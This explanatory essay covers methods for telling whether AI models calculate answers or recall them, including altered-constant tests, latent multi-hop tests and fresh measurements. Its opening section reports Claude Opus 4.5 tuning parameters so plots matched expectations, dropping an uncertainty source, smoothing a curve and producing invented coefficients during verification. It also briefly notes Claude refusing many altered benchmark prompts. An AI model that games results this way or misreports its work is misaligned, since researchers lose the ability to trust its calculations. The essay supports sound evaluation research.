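Research problems have no answer key, but researchers still expect certain results, and a model can write its steps to reach them. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a case from the last two weeks of December 2025, when Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation using only text prompts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published his account in March 2026 and has since released several newer versions of the model.

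The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from collisions between electrons and positrons. The standard approximations fail at one point in its distribution. Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and check every step.

After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors. He had asked for one plot's uncertainty band to include three sources of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one because its effect looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked Claude to verify its formulas, it produced documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper.

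The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to establish that it was wrong. Once he told the model which part to derive again from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

Standard cross-checks then exposed further errors in the equations and the code. Schwartz names two of them:

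- Renormalisation group invariance: the calculation contains an energy scale that the physicist can choose freely, so a prediction for something measurable must not depend on that choice.
- Fixed-order limits: when expanded step by step, the full formula has to reproduce the simpler calculations that it extends.

Claude carried out each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do. Neither check requires knowing the final answer, so a model can't pass one just by reaching the expected result.

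Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But in a few places all three missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a common convention for removing infinite terms, or resolve a leftover term containing the logarithm of 4π. Agreement among the three models was useful evidence, but Schwartz still had to check the calculations himself.

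He also found that Claude kept returning to textbook conventions when the paper used different ones, even after he had it write down the paper's conventions. Liu and colleagues would call this a strong-prior error.

The corrected final plot looks similar to the one Claude had altered, so comparing them by eye would not have shown which came from a valid calculation.

This is one physicist's account of one project, so it can't show how often models behave this way. When Schwartz questioned a term, Claude replied "I was just masking the problem", but he also reports that under pressure the model tended to give whatever answer he seemed to want. This admission may be another example of that, so the errors he found in the formulas and plots are better evidence than the admission.

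Newer models may take shortcuts less often, though progress has been uneven. On the same set of problems, Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 50.3% of solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, 20.4% by Opus 4.7 and 35.2% by Opus 4.8.

### Does it matter where a correct answer comes from?

Someone who asks how old Earth is wants the right number and has no reason to care whether the model calculated it. For many questions, recall is the only sensible method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a person can't work out the definition of an unfamiliar term from the question alone. An early version of Ren and colleagues' judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to general-knowledge questions, and they advise against using the judge where retrieval is the intended method.

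Knowing the expected answer can also improve a calculation. A physicist who gets 2 billion years for Earth's age will suspect a mistake and look for it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a slip that the model notices and corrects doesn't make a derivation unfaithful. Claude Opus 4.6's central charge calculation was a problem because the model changed the result without finding the error.

Guessing can be just as useful if something independent then confirms the guess. Anthropic (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro found a pattern in formulas that physicists had worked out by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The model guessed a general formula from these few cases. Another system based on GPT-5.2 then derived and proved the formula, which also agreed with an established relation that gives the result for more gluons from the results for fewer.

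Recall is a good way to get a correct answer to a familiar question, but it becomes a problem when someone relies on the derivation for anything else. A physicist who used the overlap of 28h² + 8h from Llama 4 Maverick's working would carry an error into the next calculation, even though the determinant was right. Recall can also lead to a wrong answer if a question differs slightly from the familiar one, as it did for Kimi K3.

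The main problem for a tester is that checking the derivation no longer shows whether the model could calculate a number nobody has published. This will still expose a derivation that contradicts itself. But textbooks print the method for dating Earth along with the result, so a model could also reproduce a flawless derivation from memory, and a closer reading would not reveal this.

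## How can a test tell calculation from recall?

In an altered-constant test, the tester changes a familiar value in the problem so that a memorised derivation gives the wrong answer.

### An isochron with a slope of 0.50

The meteorite isochron has a slope of about 0.618, which gives an age of 4.55 billion years. If a tester changes the slope to 0.50 and nothing else, the correct age becomes about 4.24 billion years, since ages of 4.20 and 4.25 billion years give slopes of 0.486 and 0.503. A model that answers 4.24 has used the slope. One that answers 4.54 has almost certainly recalled Earth's age, and one that answers 3.9 has probably made a mistake in the calculation.

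The tester has to recompute the answer before using the question, because the effect of changing an input is hard to guess. For example, lowering the slope by 19% lowers the age by only 7%.

| Slope in the question | Correct age (billion years) | Error of a recited 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.47 | +31% |
| 0.50 | 4.24 | +7% |
| 0.618 (original) | 4.55 | −0.2% |
| 0.70 | 4.73 | −4% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the recited answer would pass at a slope of 0.50. The tester needs a tolerance of 2% or 3%, or a slope that changes the age more, such as 0.30.

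A model can answer some changed problems correctly without doing the full calculation. Doubling both decay constants exactly halves the age, so a model could recall 4.55 billion years and divide by two. Changing the slope allows no such shortcut, although a model that knows a lower slope means a younger sample could guess an age a little below 4.54 billion years. Using several slopes makes a lucky guess unlikely.

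A model that passes may still have memorised the equation and how to solve it. That is fine if the user wants ages from isochrons. But a pass doesn't show that the model can choose a method for an unfamiliar problem or estimate inputs that nobody has measured, because the question supplies every number.

### From base nine to a new value of π

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made the method well known by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. GPT-4 did consistently worse on the changed versions, though the models tested mostly scored above chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only for the usual version.

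Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, ran a similar test with 15 constants and mathematical symbols, including π, the speed of light and the gravitational constant. They either gave a constant a new value ("redefine π as 500") or replaced it with another constant, then asked questions that depended on it. They counted an answer as anchored if it would have been right before the change. The table shows the share of anchored answers for the hardest questions and the most extreme changes.

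| Model | New value | Replaced by another constant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 27% | 53% |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 53% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 13% | 40% |

Each figure comes from only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost 7 percentage points. When the questions were multiple-choice, the largest Llama model gave the old answer to 14 of the 15 in the last column. The options included this memorised answer, which may have made the model more likely to choose it.

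Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models are more strongly influenced by what they have memorised. Part of the difference arises because a model can recite only answers it has learned, and the smallest Llama model solved 53% of the unaltered questions while the largest solved 73%. But the share of anchored answers more than doubled between them, which is too large an increase for this to explain fully. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 paper on tasks on which larger models perform worse, had already attributed failures of this kind to strong priors. Liu and colleagues gave the same cause for some errors in quantum field theory.

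### How newer models do

Newer models can often work with altered rules, but they still revert to familiar ones. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary worlds described in everyday language. The models had to work out each world's laws and then predict numbers in new situations.

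In one world, a steady push gives an object a steady speed instead of accelerating it. None of the 45 numerical predictions there had the right direction of change but a ratio taken from ordinary physics. In Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. All 60 predictions there had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong ratio, usually because the model had used a relation from ordinary physics.

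For example, if a spring oscillates with an initial amplitude of 10 centimetres and the amplitude shrinks by 1% per second, it will be 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. A model that took the 1% off the spring's energy instead, which in ordinary physics is proportional to the square of the amplitude, would get about 6 centimetres. A tester who asked only whether the amplitude shrinks would not notice the error.

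Models also sometimes make mistakes when a question redefines a symbol. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues gave three models 30 questions about logic and circuits in *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026). On the questions that redefined a symbol or component, Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71%. Those scores are consistent with one or two mistakes in seven questions, so they are weak evidence of which model is best.

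Changing the numbers in ordinary word problems lowered models' scores more on some problem sets than on others. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) replaced the numbers with others of modest size and recalculated the answers. A problem that adds 40 and half of 40, for example, might become one that adds 46 and half of 46. DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion parameters), Gemma4 (31 billion) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) lost between 12 and 26 percentage points on GSM8K, a widely used set of school problems. On two sets of shorter and more regular problems, most results stayed near or above 98%.

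A tester can also reverse a problem. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied the original answer and asked for one of the numbers from the original question. For the isochron, this would mean giving the age and asking for the slope. Models sometimes responded with the original answer, even though the question now contained it. But reversal didn't consistently lower scores. On two sets of competition problems, one DeepSeek model's score fell from 56.8% to 37.5% and one Gemma model's rose from 14.3% to 46.4%. Some problems are easier in reverse, including the isochron, because calculating a slope from an age takes no trial and error.

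### Is the altered question fair?

A model may fail an altered question because the question no longer makes sense. In the most extreme version of Stringli and colleagues' test, π becomes −10 and the model has to give Earth's surface area. The formula 4πR² then gives about −1.6 billion square kilometres, which is impossible. A model that answers 510 million has ignored the instruction but given Earth's actual area.

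Decay World may have a similar problem. Zhang keeps ordinary mechanics except for the steady loss, and one of the shrinking quantities is the radius of an orbit. A body in a gravitational orbit normally moves faster as the orbit shrinks, but the 1% rule requires it to slow down. Some of the 23 wrong ratios could come from conflicts like this.

A slope of 0.50 is safer because rocks that formed together 4.24 billion years ago could really have it, without any change to the laws of physics. The tester should avoid calling the rocks meteorites, since a model that has learned the age of meteorites might respond that they are older.

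A model that objects or refuses has not recited anything, so the tester should count these responses separately. One of Thota and colleagues' questions described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as doing the opposite of its normal function. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard one. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways. The strongest models mostly handled the changes, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts.

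An altered question may also be harder for reasons unrelated to recall. Researchers disagreed about whether this explains failures on puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved them about as well as people once it could run code to count positions in the new alphabet, and attributes the earlier failures to trouble with counting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) replies that code helped mainly on puzzles that needed only counting, and less on tasks such as sorting. Both papers can be right, since a failure can have more than one cause.

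Several precautions help to separate difficulty from recall:

- The tester keeps the new numbers about as large as the old ones, as Barker and colleagues did.
- A simple extra question checks that the model has understood the change. Wu and colleagues asked which number follows another in base nine. For the isochron, the tester could ask whether a lower slope means an older or a younger sample.
- The tester runs the original question again as well. Barker and colleagues altered problems that a model had already solved, and some of those first successes were probably lucky. Accuracy would then fall a little on a second attempt even if nothing had changed.
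- The tester counts how many wrong answers match the memorised one. If the question is merely harder, the wrong answers should scatter. If the model is reciting, they should cluster at 4.54.

The last precaution is the most useful, because a drop in accuracy alone can't show that the model relied on recall.

### Combining facts without writing anything down

In another test, the tester asks a question that requires two facts and has the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. For example, the tester might ask which element's atomic number is the age at which Tolstoy died. Tolstoy died at 82, and element 82 is lead. If the model answers correctly and hasn't seen these facts combined before, it must have combined them internally.

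It is hard to be sure that a model hasn't seen the combination. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test allowed a shortcut. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together.

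Yang and colleagues removed every question whose first and last elements appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They then counted how often models combined two facts they knew separately. The best models did so about 80% of the time when the connecting fact was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

Invented facts rule out recall more completely. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on made-up facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could give the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance.

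The set-up partly caused this failure. Models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or prompt, or when one of the facts was real. For example, a model trained to believe that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that a test can wrongly show failure as well as success. An invented fact learned in a short extra round of training may be harder for a model to use than a fact that appeared throughout its original training.

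By January 2026, models were much better at combining real facts in this way. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer would have succeeded less than 5% of the time. All the models tested were at or near chance on four-step questions. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester used a workaround, and the model may still have done some hidden reasoning.

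The prompts behind these scores listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Extra text can therefore help a model even when the text contains no reasoning, so the content of the steps may not be the only reason a model does better with a chain of thought.

A model therefore does not always do its calculation in the written steps. For a problem with two or three steps, it may have worked out the answer internally and then written an explanation. A longer calculation is more likely to depend on the written steps. Solving the isochron equation by hand means trying several ages and carrying several digits each time, which seems well beyond what models could do without writing out steps in January 2026. But this limit has been changing, so a tester should measure it for each model.

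A test can ask for an immediate answer to the altered problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a version of this on school maths problems. It changes one number in each problem that a model can solve with its written reasoning removed. If the model keeps giving the old answer, it had probably memorised it. If the answer changes correctly, the model can do the calculation without writing it down.

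The tester can also edit the model's steps. If the model has written the correct λ235, the tester replaces it with a value 5% higher and lets the model continue. If the final age doesn't change and there is no sign that the model noticed the edit, the model didn't use that line to get the age.

### Numbers that no model can have memorised

A new measurement can't be in the training text. The blogger dynomight, in *LLMs predict my coffee*, asked models for an equation describing how boiling water cools in a ceramic mug, given the amount of water, the mug's weight and a room temperature of 20 °C. The answer depends on evaporation, the shape of the mug and other details that the question leaves out, so answering required judging which effects mattered.

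Six models returned an equation. Their predictions ranged from 71 to 90 °C one minute after pouring, and from 63 to 71 °C after five minutes. Two of them effectively assumed that the water and the mug reached the same temperature instantly, so their curves start at about 73 °C. dynomight then boiled the water and measured its temperature. It cooled faster than the models predicted at first, and more slowly later. The predictions were all reasonable, but none was very good. Claude 4.6 Opus's was probably the closest.

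The temperatures come from a single cup, so the result has no stated uncertainty. To use it as a reference value, a tester would repeat the experiment several times to see how much the temperatures vary. The measurements are also online now, so future models may train on them, and a fresh test will need a different mug.

A simulator can supply new values with less effort. In *PhysMent* (2026), the model works inside a physics simulation with 26 tools. It has to decide what to measure, for example by pushing an object and watching what happens, and the simulation provides the correct answer. That answer is correct for the simulated world, which may differ from the real one.

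Researchers can also write new problems. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) used completely new problems about modified theories of gravity, and a leading model given algebra software and worked examples solved most of them. Writing such problems requires experts, and their answers can be wrong, as Chandra and colleagues found with their unpublished problems.

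A tester can also use values published after the model's training ended, as long as nobody could have guessed them from older values. A model trained before NIST's latest measurement of the gravitational constant could repeat the old recommended value and be within 0.01% of the new one. The tester has to know when training ended and switch off the model's search tool.

### A small test set

Each of these methods prevents a different kind of false pass, so a tester can combine them.

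| Part | False pass it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar values | Passing an altered question only because the model never knew the original answer | Very little |
| Obscure values | Passing because the value is famous | Finding and checking sources |
| Altered versions | Reciting the usual result | Solving each version again |
| Repeated runs | Getting one lucky answer | Many more answers to generate |
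| Hidden targets | Adjusting the steps to reach the expected result | Leaving out context that could help the model catch mistakes |
| Scored steps | Reaching the right result through wrong steps | Expert time |
| Fresh measurements | Having memorised both the method and the result | An experiment, usable only until someone publishes it |

A modest version of the test might ask for 10 familiar and 30 obscure values, five times each. It could add five calculations, each in its original form and three altered forms, with every form run ten times. That makes 200 short answers and 200 derivations. Reading them takes more work than generating them. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of 40 derivations will need almost seven hours.

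Software can do some of this work if the model must report certain intermediate values. For a slope of 0.50, the numerator of the fraction in the isochron equation, (e^(λ235·t) − 1), should be about 64, and the denominator, (e^(λ238·t) − 1), about 0.93. The model shouldn't score its own steps, because in Zhang's three worlds, models reviewing their earlier work wrongly reported no error in 67% to 83% of the attempts that contained one.

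The tester hides the target by calling the samples "rocks from an unnamed body" and not mentioning Earth, so the prompt doesn't cue the known answer of 4.54 billion years. At least one altered version should still mention Earth or meteorites, to test whether that cue moves the model's answer toward the known age.

An altered version of the problem could have no valid answer. It could give the isochron a slope of 0.03, although every positive age gives a slope above 0.046. The correct response is that no valid age exists. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) includes problems of this type, in which an added statement contradicts the rest.

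The tester should fix the answers and tolerances before seeing any results. Polat and colleagues froze their answer key and stored a digital fingerprint of it so any later change would show. For exact constants, they accepted a shortened value if its digits were correct. For measured constants, they allowed for the difference between the 2018 and 2022 recommended values, so a model wasn't penalised for using the older edition. They also found that their software had been dropping exponents when it read the models' answers, which could make a correct value wrong by many orders of magnitude.

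The tester also needs a rule for deciding when a drop in accuracy matters. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* applies one to problems that a model always solves in their original form. It calls the success robust if accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points on the altered version where the model does worst, and spurious if it falls by 25 or more, leaving cases in between unlabeled.

Ten runs per version are barely enough for this rule. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem in any version and happens to solve the original ten times out of ten. The chance that it solves a given altered version seven times or fewer is 7%. With three altered versions, the chance that at least one falls that low is

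1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20

About one in five such problems would therefore look spurious by chance. More runs reduce these false alarms. Another option, which needs fewer runs, is to rerun only the versions that failed and examine the wrong answers. A model that answers 3.9, 4.1 and 4.4 billion years has a different problem from one that answers 4.54 billion every time.
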